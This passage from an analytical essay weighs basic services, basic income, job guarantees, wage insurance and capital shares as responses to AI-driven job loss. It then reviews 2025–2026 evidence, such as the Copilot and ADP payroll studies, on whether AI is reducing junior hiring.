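Critics further to the left think the proposal is too modest. New Socialist's *Universal Basic Services Won't Fix Our Economy* concedes that free services shelter people from the market better than a UBI would. But it calls the benefits meagre and blames the decision to cover the plan's full cost through taxes. It also objects that neither policy changes who owns the means of production, so the distribution of wealth and power would stay the same.

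Critics are right that the benefits are small for most households, but they overlook the housing plan when they say ownership would not change. The plan would add 1.5 million homes to the social housing stock, and the tenants of those homes would no longer pay private landlords, though the ownership of factories and data centres would stay the same. Affordability is also more than a political excuse. A government that issues its own currency can always find the money, but it cannot create bricklayers, and if the building industry is already busy, building social housing will delay other homes.

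Lombardozzi and Pitts object that both policies leave the basic relations of capitalism in place, so people without property would still depend on wages, money and the state. They grant that UBS deals more directly with what people lack and leaves more room for collective action. But they fault the 2017 plan for leaving out the care of children and the elderly, much of which women do without pay. They put more hope in workers' struggles than in government provision.

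Coote and Percy's version answers the complaint about care, since it includes childcare and adult social care. Secure housing could also help the struggles that Lombardozzi and Pitts favour, because workers who do not risk eviction can stay on strike for longer. The pair's warning about dependence on the state remains sound, but it applies no more to a council tenant than to someone living on a UBI.

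### Cash and services together

Büchs (2021), in *Sustainable welfare*, argues that UBI and UBS complement each other, because UBI affects what people can consume and UBS more directly affects what the economy produces. In the town with twelve households, the grant and the new homes worked best together. The results would also depend on how governments regulate markets and who makes the decisions. If a town forbids building, landlords may take the grant through higher rents, and a free housing service will have a waiting list.

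Many people on both sides accept some combination of services and cash. Standing sees no contradiction between good public services and a basic income. The Hot or Cool Institute, which publishes research on sustainable living, says the case for UBS includes everyone's right to a sufficient cash income, though not an unconditional grant to all. The 2017 report modelled a taxable payment of £20 a week alongside its services. The payment would have replaced child benefit and reduced pensions and other benefits by the same amount, so the poorest tenth would have gained only about £3 a week.

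The remaining dispute is mostly about what to pay for first. The RSA would rather put the £42 billion towards UBI. Morning Star's *Should socialists support a universal basic income* (2026) disagrees and calls UBI a red herring. Trammell and Ho describe UBS as an uncommon proposal among people who plan for very advanced AI. That is a little surprising, since even very capable machines would not end a shortage of land for housing.

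Governments have continued to extend individual services. In November 2025, New Mexico began offering free childcare to families at every income level, which it expected to save them about $12,000 per child a year. State officials estimated that a fully universal system would need about 5,000 more childcare workers. Until the state finds them, some parents entitled to free childcare will be unable to get a place.

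## The case for jobs, insurance or capital shares instead

UBI and UBS both support people whether or not they work. Some people who take automation seriously would rather keep everyone in paid work, insure those who lose their jobs, or give each person a share of income-earning capital.

These responses rest on different assumptions about how long joblessness will last. Insurance supports people until they find another job, so it depends on their finding one. A job guarantee can work even if there are too few private jobs for decades, as long as there is still something useful for people to do. Capital shares could support people even after machines do nearly all work, but small holdings grow slowly, so relying on them makes sense only if that point is a long way off.

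### What people lose besides pay

The textile mill in Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna, shut down in 1929–30, and about three-quarters of the 478 families ended up on unemployment relief. In their 1933 study of the village, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that people did less with their free time once it was unlimited. Loans from the workers' library fell by nearly half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one woman who longed to return to the factory and said it was "not only for the money".

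But the villagers had also become very poor. Families the researchers classed as "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month per adult, while "apathetic" ones had 19. Villagers could also lose their relief for taking small paid jobs. Marienthal therefore shows how badly people fared when they lacked work, money and permission to earn all at once, but not how much each contributed.

Jahoda later argued that the main harm came from losing five things a job provides besides pay: a structure for the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. The psychologist David Fryer replied that poverty causes most of the harm, because people without money cannot plan their lives. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reports that a study of unemployed Australians supports both views. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of low well-being. Status,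 time structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not.

A September 2026 review by Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind covers several groups of people who live without ordinary jobs or could afford to. In American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was under $400,000, too little for most people to retire on early, but in one of the American studies it was $7.2 million. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, people who lost their jobs when a plant closed had a 79% higher risk of death that year, and the risk was still 11% higher 20 years later.

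Most retirees, however, are content without a job. The exceptions are largely the 20–30% who feel they were forced to stop working, and their well-being declines much as it does in unemployment. Among older people, as little as an hour of volunteering a week is associated with better health and a stronger sense of purpose. So people can do well without paid work, particularly if they chose to leave it and have something else to do.

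Chan and colleagues conclude that purely material measures such as a UBI are valuable but "highly insufficient". Their evidence supports this for people who lose a job they wanted, since a monthly payment would not restore their status or their choice. But the review leaves out basic income trials, so it has no direct evidence about recipients. A UBI would also give some people more choice, such as a warehouse worker who wants to leave but cannot afford to.

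### Paid work compared with cash

To separate the value of work from the value of the wage, Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where refugees may not legally take formal jobs. They assigned people at random to three groups:

- The first group got a job for eight weeks. On about three days a week, they spent roughly two and a half hours walking around their part of the camp and recording what their neighbours were doing.
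- The second group got the same amount of money for answering a weekly survey.
- The third group answered the survey for a small fee.

The researchers combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar outcomes into one index. Compared with the small-fee group, the job raised the index by 0.21 units. The cash raised it by 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People with jobs were also ten percentage points less likely to be depressed, in a population where 78% had been depressed at the start.

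After the eight weeks, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. Of these, 77% would turn down about $2.50 for an easier activity to keep working, which was as much as the average participant had saved at the start.

This is strong evidence that a job can help in ways that the same money does not, but weaker evidence against a UBI, because eight weeks of cash cannot give anyone the lasting security that supporters of a UBI promise. The refugees also had very little else to do, and spent about eight waking hours a day resting or idle. The work was light, sociable and part-time, so the results might not hold for a night shift in a meat-packing plant. An earlier version of the paper (2021) reports that the benefits were concentrated among men.

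The best evidence on a job guarantee comes from Marienthal itself, now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. In October 2020 Austria's public employment service began offering a paid job to every resident who had been out of work for more than a year, and nobody had to accept. The service expected each place in the programme to cost about €30,000 a year, roughly what it thought a year of one person's long-term unemployment cost the public.

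Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated the programme in three ways. They paired similar people among the first participants, about 60 in all, and drew lots to decide who in each pair would start first. Those still waiting served as a comparison group. They also compared the municipality with a weighted mix of other towns that had resembled it before the programme. Finally, they compared participants with similar people in those towns.

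Participants' finances and other aspects of their well-being improved, but their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the municipality fell sharply. Total unemployment fell by slightly less, according to the 2022 version of the study, and the researchers found no sign that other residents had lost jobs because of the programme. That was a risk because a public workshop could take customers from private firms and put their employees out of work. But the programme was tiny, and an employment service that can find suitable work for 60 people may not be able to do so for 600,000.

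### Is it the work or the end of the stigma?

A job could improve people's lives because the work itself is good for them, or because it removes the stigma of being unemployed. The German pensioners in the earlier discussion of blame became happier when they moved from unemployment to retirement. Retirement gave them no work, which suggests that stigma causes much of the harm of unemployment.

Kasy and Lehner found something similar in Gramatneusiedl, where future participants reported higher well-being, status and social inclusion before they started than people in other towns who could not join. They had not yet done any work, so its daily routine cannot explain the gain. Relief at the prospect of a secure wage might explain it just as well as the end of stigma does.

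The refugee experiment supports the other explanation. Only 11% of participants had worked in the previous month, so being jobless can hardly have made anyone stand out, yet having a job still helped. The researchers found little evidence that social contact or serving the community explained the benefit. But the clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families, which is a kind of status even where nobody looks down on the jobless.

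Both explanations are probably partly true, and a job guarantee addresses both as long as people regard the jobs as real. This gets harder as machines improve. If everybody knew that an AI system could do a guaranteed job better for a few cents, the wage would in effect be a welfare benefit that required people to show up. Public jobs would then have to be work that people want a human to do, such as keeping a lonely patient company.

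Permanent public jobs can also discourage people from taking private work, an effect that a short programme cannot show. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, usually with good pay and light duties. These employees reported being happier than those in private firms, but many young people preferred to stay unemployed and wait for a government post. After oil prices fell in 2014, governments struggled to move citizens into private jobs. A job guarantee that pays the minimum wage would be less attractive than a Gulf government job, so it would draw fewer people away from private employers.

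### Insuring jobs and wages

Unemployment insurance protects middle earners better than a UBI does if they find new work quickly. In most American states, it pays about half of previous earnings, up to a cap, for up to 26 weeks. An accountant who earned $50,000 and received the full half would get $12,500 over six months, while a UBI of $12,000 a year would pay her $6,000. After a year without work, the two would have paid about the same. After three years, the UBI would have paid $36,000 and the insurance still $12,500.

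Governments can extend unemployment benefits when jobs are scarce. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) cites evidence that longer benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work. It also says that the American triggers for extensions can act late and unevenly. Timing could matter a great deal with AI. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* mentions research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of recessions. If so, many people would claim benefits at once. During the pandemic, many states took months to pay emergency extensions.

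Wage insurance helps people who have found new work at lower pay. Suppose a clerk who earned $20 an hour can now find only childcare work at $12. Insurance that covers half of the loss would add $4, bringing her pay to $16 an hour until the payments ended, typically after two years. Unlike unemployment benefit, it rewards her for accepting the job.

The United States has tried wage insurance for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Because the scheme was open only to people aged 50 and over, Hyman and co-authors (2024) could compare workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The scheme paid for itself, as the government spent less on unemployment benefits and collected more income tax.

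Trials elsewhere were less successful. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks, but the offer hardly changed how quickly they returned to work. Few eligible Germans used a similar scheme for older workers, and evaluators could not establish that it increased employment. The American result may therefore depend on the workers covered, who were older and had lost jobs in shrinking industries.

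Wage insurance also depends on vacancies. If there are 90 jobs for 100 people, a worker who accepts a job sooner because of the subsidy may be taking it from somebody else. A study that compares eligible with ineligible workers would count her new job as a benefit and could miss the other person's loss. The economist Robert Litan has proposed a larger scheme for workers displaced by AI, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Such schemes make sense if AI mostly pushes people into other jobs, but they would do much less if employers stopped hiring. If pay never recovered, the government would have to subsidise wages permanently.

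### A share of the capital

Universal basic capital (UBC) would give every person a stake in income-producing assets, such as shares. Unlike cash from the treasury, shares can gain value if AI raises profits at the expense of wages, which helps make up for their owners' lost pay. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares may fall, but their owners still have their salaries. This protection works only if people own shares in the companies that profit, and AI firms may be private or foreign, or may compete so hard that customers get most of the gains.

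One way to provide universal basic capital (UBC) is through individual accounts. The US government deposits $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money earns 5% a year after inflation, the account will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18, and spending each year's return would give her $120 a year. If she left it all invested until 65, she would have about $23,800 and an income of $1,190 a year. The account would take about 137 years to provide $40,000 a year. Even if AI tripled the return to 15%, it would take about 40 years. At the original 5%, the government would have to deposit about $332,000 at her birth for the account to replace a $40,000 salary by the time she turned 18.

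Small accounts are useful savings, but they can't support a 45-year-old who loses her job next year. Larger deposits would help sooner, and so would giving people assets that already exist.

In a public wealth fund, the state owns assets on everyone's behalf. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in such a fund and pays residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a government could build a fund from AI. Firms that receive large public research grants, public computing or government contracts would give the fund 1% to 5% of their equity, and a levy on automation would add money. The returns would pay for a citizens' dividend, insurance for displaced workers, education and public services. This is only a proposal, and the levy would require the state to work out how much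 of each task's value came from people and how much from machines.

OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a more ambitious plan in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". Large companies would give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would distribute both to all adult citizens. Altman estimated that each could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade if company and land values doubled. That is less than the 2025 poverty guideline for a person living alone, but it would arrive far sooner than income from a small account because the fund would not have to wait for its assets to grow. After ten years, more than a fifth of each company would have passed to the public. The plan is in effect a tax on capital and has the same difficulties as other such taxes.

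In *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, Mills (2025) proposes passing a similar tax on corporate equity now but collecting it only once an index of job disruption reaches a set level. This would avoid taxing companies for a problem that may never occur, but it would leave little in the fund if it does.

The shared ownership that Altman now favours could take the form of public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", according to Knight. Under the latter, everyone would own a slice of AI computing capacity that they could use or sell. People would have to sell theirs to pay the rent, so their income would depend on the price of computing. If computing became abundant, a fixed amount would soon be worth very little, though a fixed percentage of all capacity would hold its value better. Altman's company sells computing to the public, so he has a commercial interest in a scheme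 that distributes it.

Some supporters prefer share ownership to a UBI because a future government can cut a benefit more easily than it can confiscate shares. Trammell and Ho understand the wish for a stronger guarantee, but they point out that nearly every developed country already makes large, continuing transfers to people whose labour is not highly valued, above all the elderly. A UBI could last as long. The difference in security may also be smaller than it seems, since a state that could abolish a UBI could also tax dividends heavily.

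### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's framework includes many of these measures and details what the company recommends at each of the three levels of American unemployment described in the discussion of UBI.

| Unemployment | Main measures | Who would get income support |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts for everyone in stages, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain staff and keep them | People on existing unemployment insurance, and those who take lower-paid jobs after displacement |
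| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, aid for badly affected industries, monthly payments for basic needs | Also people whose insurance has run out, and new job seekers who can document their search |
| Above historical peaks | Still longer insurance, wider basic needs payments, new taxes, more public jobs in work that needs people | Also underemployed people and those who never qualified for insurance |

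The capital accounts come first because they need decades to grow. Anthropic acknowledges that they would not cushion job losses in the near term.

The monthly payments in the middle tier look a little like a basic income, since they are meant to secure food, housing and health care. But a displaced worker would get them only after exhausting her insurance, and someone entering the labour market would have to show that she had been looking for a job for some time. A self-employed illustrator who loses her clients might meet neither condition. People who agreed to fill shortages in fields such as care or education would receive more. At this level Anthropic would also support rules to slow displacement, provided they applied to every firm.

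In the most severe tier, benefits would gradually converge on a common minimum, because it becomes hard to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former cleaner after both have been out of work for several years. This is closer to a guaranteed minimum income than to insurance. Anthropic does not say whether recipients would still have to look for work. A UBI and much larger capital accounts are among the possible additions, but the company says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" at this level.

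Anthropic's reliance on the unemployment rate is a weakness. When 20 people in the invented town gave up looking for work, its rate fell to 4.8%, which would have moved the town down to the mildest tier. Anthropic expects some people to stop searching in the worst case, so the trigger could fail when it is most needed. It also advises governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, but sets no thresholds for them. The gap between the upper tiers is also wide. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, so on a literal reading the country would still be in the middle tier at 20%.

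Anthropic also warns that some of its early measures could do harm if joblessness proves permanent, because they tie income more closely to employment. A tax credit for keeping staff, for example, gives people time to adjust in a two-year slump, but after ten years it may only be paying firms to employ people they do not need.

### Choosing without knowing how long it will last

Nobody can yet say whether joblessness from AI would last two years or forty. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), who analysed several long-term scenarios for the American economy, therefore consider policies that work across different scenarios especially valuable. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026), economists at Google DeepMind, assess eleven policies by how well they would hold up across scenarios, how much they would protect people's welfare, whether they would preserve people's agency and democratic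 power, and how feasible they are.

The policies discussed here do unevenly on the first of these tests:

| Policy | A two-year slump | Decades of too few good jobs | Machines do nearly all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Works well | Runs out, or becomes a permanent benefit | Misses people who have never worked |
| Wage insurance | Helps if there are vacancies | Needs a lasting subsidy | Has few wages to top up |
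| Job guarantee | Slow to set up | Works well if the jobs are useful | Limited to work that people want from humans |
| Small capital accounts | Almost no help | Modest help after several decades | Far too small |
| Large public wealth fund | Helps only if it already exists | Adds to low pay | Can replace wages if the fund owns enough |

No policy in the table does well in every column, which is a good reason to combine them. For example, unemployment insurance could cover the first year, and anyone still out of work after that could get a guaranteed job, while a public fund grows.

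A separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 measures across scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. It recommends starting with a negative income tax and support for particular industries. The comparison used an automated, multi-agent method, so the ranking is a structured judgement, not evidence from real programmes. Still, a good reason to start with a negative income tax is that it responds to low income whatever the cause, so officials don't have to decide whether a slump is temporary or whether AI caused it.

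A negative income tax can also produce the same final incomes as a UBI, so anyone who wants protection against every scenario may end up with a policy close to the UBI that these alternatives were supposed to replace. A UBI would not give people the status or daily structure that the refugees and the residents of Gramatneusiedl gained from a job. A government could also offer guaranteed jobs that people are free to decline.

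## Is AI already causing lasting unemployment?

American unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, below the roughly 5% for which Anthropic designed its mildest set of measures. If AI were already putting large numbers of people out of work for good, the rate should be rising. But unemployment can also fall because people stop looking for work, and AI could be harming groups too small to move the national average.

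### What the unemployment rate misses

The unemployment rate fell in November because fewer people were working or looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people. The participation rate slipped to 61.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

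The loss of 6,000 jobs means little by itself, because early estimates can be wrong by far more than that. J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had just lowered its September estimate by 57,000. The changes over a whole year are more informative. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, but the labour force shrank by about 1 million, which implies that slightly fewer people had jobs than a year before. The Bureau's separate survey of employers did show job growth over the year, but at a modest average of 67,000 a month.

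A labour force can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, such as retirement and lower immigration. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, a research firm, thought the economy was at or near full employment, with few idle people left to hire. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, instead described a "low hire, low fire" economy. Pay data support Long's view, because hourly wages rose 3.0% over the year while prices rose about 3.7%, and employers short of workers would probably have had to offer more.

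When firms do little hiring or firing, people with jobs are fairly safe, but unemployed people take longer to find work. Demos' *Congress Can't Fix Affordability While Overlooking the Long-Term Unemployed* (2026) reports that 28% of unemployed Americans in November had been looking for at least six months, compared with a low of about 20% before the pandemic. Demos is an advocacy group, but it cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, which attributes almost all of the increase in long-term unemployment to unemployed people finding jobs more slowly, and very little to layoffs.

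The rise in the long-term unemployed's share of all unemployed people is the most worrying of the national figures, because such increases have historically followed recessions and this one did not. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) dates the start of the rise to early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. But the long-term unemployed were only 1.1% of the labour force in September 2026, about the same as a year earlier. Their share of all unemployed people can grow because fewer people are newly out of work.

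The increase in long-term unemployment has been largest among mid-career workers with at least four years of college. Of the unemployed in this group, 29% have been looking for work for six months or more, up from 22% in 2018–19. Long-term unemployment is less common among younger jobseekers. The clearest damage in studies of AI and hiring is among young workers, so if AI were the main cause, one would expect them to fare worst.

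### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most widely quoted figures on AI and job loss come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new jobs and counts the job cuts that American employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) records 75,321 cuts in November, 71% more than in October. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same period of 2025.

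Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of the job cuts announced in November, or 28%. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports 142,393 such cuts for the year, about 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than a year earlier. Technology companies had dominated the count, but many of the November cuts were announced by insurers and makers of consumer products.

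Even at face value, these numbers are small for a country with a labour force of about 172 million. If all 142,393 people had lost their jobs and stayed unemployed, the unemployment rate would be less than 0.1 percentage points higher.

An employer's stated reason for cutting jobs is also weak evidence of the cause. A chief executive whose sales are falling may prefer to tell shareholders that AI is making the company more efficient, while one who is replacing staff with software may blame the economy to avoid bad publicity. The count could be too high or too low. It also jumped from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November. AI's ability to do office work did not improve that much in a month, so the count must depend heavily on when a few large companies make their announcements.

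Some of the announced cuts may not happen for years, if at all. The household-goods company Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 and gives AI as one of its reasons. It could make some of these cuts by not replacing people who retire. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, who sees no sign in employment figures that AI is replacing workers on a large scale.

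Counts of layoffs also leave out new graduates whom firms no longer recruit because AI does the junior work.

### Fewer jobs for young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence about those graduates comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month using records from the payroll company ADP. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or do, and divided them into five groups.

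Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at the firms they studied grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. If both groups had started at 100 workers, they would have ended at 89 and 110. The researchers therefore say that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

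The 19% measures how far young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen relative to other occupations, not the share of young people whom AI has made jobless. Suppose that 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and that ten would-be programmers become electricians instead. The numbers are now 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although everyone has a job. Such switching may explain part of the real gap, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. But employment grew in every older age group, so switching is unlikely to explain all of it.

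Even if the gap consisted entirely of jobless people, it could be hard to see in the national unemployment figures. If three of every 100 workers were young people in exposed occupations, and 19% of them lost their jobs and found nothing else, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.6 percentage points. The rate fell by almost that much last year for other reasons.

The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and hardly at all from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or growing in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. There has been little effect on base pay.

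Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they are describing a pattern and not estimating what AI caused. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), their summary of the results, gives several reasons for caution:

- The gap shrinks when they allow for how much education an occupation requires. This could mean that something else has hurt the market for graduates, or that AI affects graduates most because it is good at what they learned from books.
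- Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.
- The gap is larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys.
- Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring still point the same way, but depend more than before on the details of the method.

Other evidence does point to AI. Higher interest rates are a popular alternative explanation because they hit technology firms hard in 2022 and 2023, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations. It is also hard to explain with interest rates why the gap affects only the young and is largest where AI replaces tasks. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but the payroll data cannot establish how much.

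### Comparing firms that adopted AI earlier and later

The best way to measure AI's effect on hiring would be to give it to some firms at random. Comparing firms that bought AI with firms that didn't can mislead, because the buyers may have been growing faster anyway. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses the way large companies buy software as a substitute for random assignment.

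A study of GitHub Copilot, an AI system that helps programmers write code, covered 5,414 multinational firms that together employ 38% of American programmers. All of them already stored their code with GitHub and regularly reviewed that contract. Those reviews are a convenient time to adopt Copilot because they bring together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who would have to approve it. The firms had set their review schedules before Copilot existed, so the timing of each firm's first review after the January 2023 launch was nearly random.

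One year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers. Only about one firm in five adopted because of the review, so the effect on those firms must be several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate a 29% fall, from about 55 technical hires a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change.

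Two checks support a causal interpretation. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals. If the reviews had merely coincided with budget cuts, hiring should have fallen in both cases.

Copilot did not increase separations (dismissals, resignations and other departures). It also did not change the number of technical employees within a year. But sixteen fewer hires a quarter is only 0.2% of the average firm's 8,000 employees, so even a sharp drop in recruitment would take years to make much difference to the size of the workforce.

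This is the strongest evidence so far that AI reduces hiring, but it covers one kind of work at large companies. It does not show what happened to the engineers these firms did not hire, who may have found jobs at smaller firms or in other technical roles. The total effect on jobs could also be worse than the estimate if adopters took customers from rivals, which then cut jobs. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject. It is unclear which result would suit Microsoft, because saving labour appeals to buyers but alarms the public.

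Raymond and Dillon also estimate that wider troubles in technical occupations account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. Even firms that never adopted Copilot cut their monthly hiring rate from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones, as the payroll study does, could lead researchers to wrongly attribute some of that slump to AI.

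### AI agents and job advertisements

Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, when most programmers used AI to suggest code or answer questions. Since then, AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, have become common. At OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models, agents' share of all text processed rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

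In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) used these records to study 1,784 listed American companies. They had no direct data on which companies used agents, so they counted a company as highly exposed if its shares tended to do better than the market would predict in weeks when the use of agents grew quickly. They then compared exposure with the number of jobs each company advertised.

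In September 2025, Anthropic released a much more capable version of Claude Code, its agent for programmers. After the release, companies with higher exposure advertised fewer jobs than others. A difference of one standard deviation in exposure, roughly the difference between an average company and one in the top sixth, was associated with 4.7% lower growth in job advertisements over six months. There was no such relation before the release. The effect was concentrated in jobs below senior level, and advertised wages did not fall.

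The timing and the agreement with the Copilot study about junior jobs are suggestive. But a company's share price can move together with the use of agents for many reasons, and each estimate of exposure is based on about 26 weeks of prices. Borri and colleagues show that the companies they class as exposed later mention AI agents more often in their financial reports, which supports the measure but doesn't prove that those companies replaced anyone. Because the study compares companies with one another, it can show that exposed companies advertised fewer jobs than others, but not how many jobs the country gained or lost.

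Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and AI makes it easier to write advertisements that employers don't seriously intend to fill. The results are an early sign of weaker demand for junior staff, but they don't show whether the people who would have applied are now unemployed.

### Evidence that AI has had little effect

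Some of the decline in exposed occupations may have begun long before ChatGPT. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, scored more than 19,000 task descriptions by whether they mainly involve producing work, such as drafting a report, or judging whether work is right. White-collar occupations with more production tasks have grown more slowly in every period he examined since 2012, with no break in this pattern after 2022. Most of the difference in growth is between broad families of occupations.

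A researcher who looked only at the years since 2022 could easily mistake this old trend for an effect of AI. But Gan's finding does not rule out a recent effect. When he ranked occupations by exposure to AI instead, the more exposed ones fell further behind in 2022–25 than in 2019–22, although his method cannot establish why. He also tested for a decline in the employment of young workers and found none, but his test could not measure hiring, which is where the other studies find the change.

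Remote work is another possible cause, because the jobs that AI can help with can often be done from home. Gan describes a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrinks sharply, and often becomes undetectable, once they account for remote work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after a similar adjustment. The Copilot study is less open to this objection because it compares firms by the dates of their contract reviews.

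In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. The 2025 version of their study found no significant effect of AI chatbots on either, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out average changes of more than a percent or two. This is good evidence that people who already had jobs were not losing work to chatbots in 2023 and 2024. But the study left out graduates who had not found jobs, and it covered a period before AI agents became widespread.

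In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in US unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. They did find tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but independent researchers have found much the same.

Official studies from two other countries found no general collapse in employment, though their findings on hiring differ. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests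 a general cause, such as a weak economy.

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because some measure hiring and others measure total employment. A firm can halve its intake of graduates while its total staff barely changes, so a study of hiring finds a large effect and a study of employment finds none. The remaining disagreement is over how much of the fall in junior hiring is due to AI. AI accounts for a substantial part of the fall among programmers at large firms, but nobody has a comparably good estimate for most other occupations.

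### What permanent joblessness would look like

Fewer entry-level openings can permanently raise unemployment without leaving anyone permanently unemployed. If AI makes junior jobs scarcer and graduates take six months to find one instead of three, twice as many of them are unemployed at any time, for as long as jobs are that hard to find. Each graduate still finds a job eventually, but loses three months' pay, and perhaps some later earnings if the first job is a poor one.

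Job loss is different because it affects people who have rent or a mortgage to pay and skills built up in one occupation. Neither the Copilot study nor the payroll study finds much of it. It may be starting at some insurers and consumer-goods companies, but the only evidence is the companies' own announcements. Someone who loses a job to AI may find another, as most displaced workers have done in the past.

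Claim 1, that automation will leave many people without paid work for longer than a few months, is partly about such delays and partly about people who never get back into work. A researcher who wanted to show the second would have to follow the same people for years. Several observations would be strong evidence:

- Young people who trained for exposed occupations in 2023 are still less likely to have a job at 30 than similar people who trained for other occupations. If the two groups have the same employment rate by then, AI only delayed their careers.
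- People who lose jobs in exposed occupations return to work much less often than other displaced workers, even after retraining or accepting lower pay. In the American survey for 2023–25, about two-thirds of long-serving displaced workers were back in work by January 2026.
- The long-term unemployed, together with people who want a job but have stopped looking, become a growing share of all adults aged 25 to 54. Restricting the figure to these ages removes most students and pensioners, so an ageing population would not distort it much.
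- Output per worker grows quickly for several years while the share of those adults in paid work keeps falling. Slow growth in both would point to a weak economy, as Benanav argues about earlier decades.

A recession could produce the first three for a few years, so they would have to continue after the economy recovered. They would also have to be clearly worse in places and occupations where firms use more AI. The robot studies met that last condition, but even they found lasting damage in particular towns, not nationwide.

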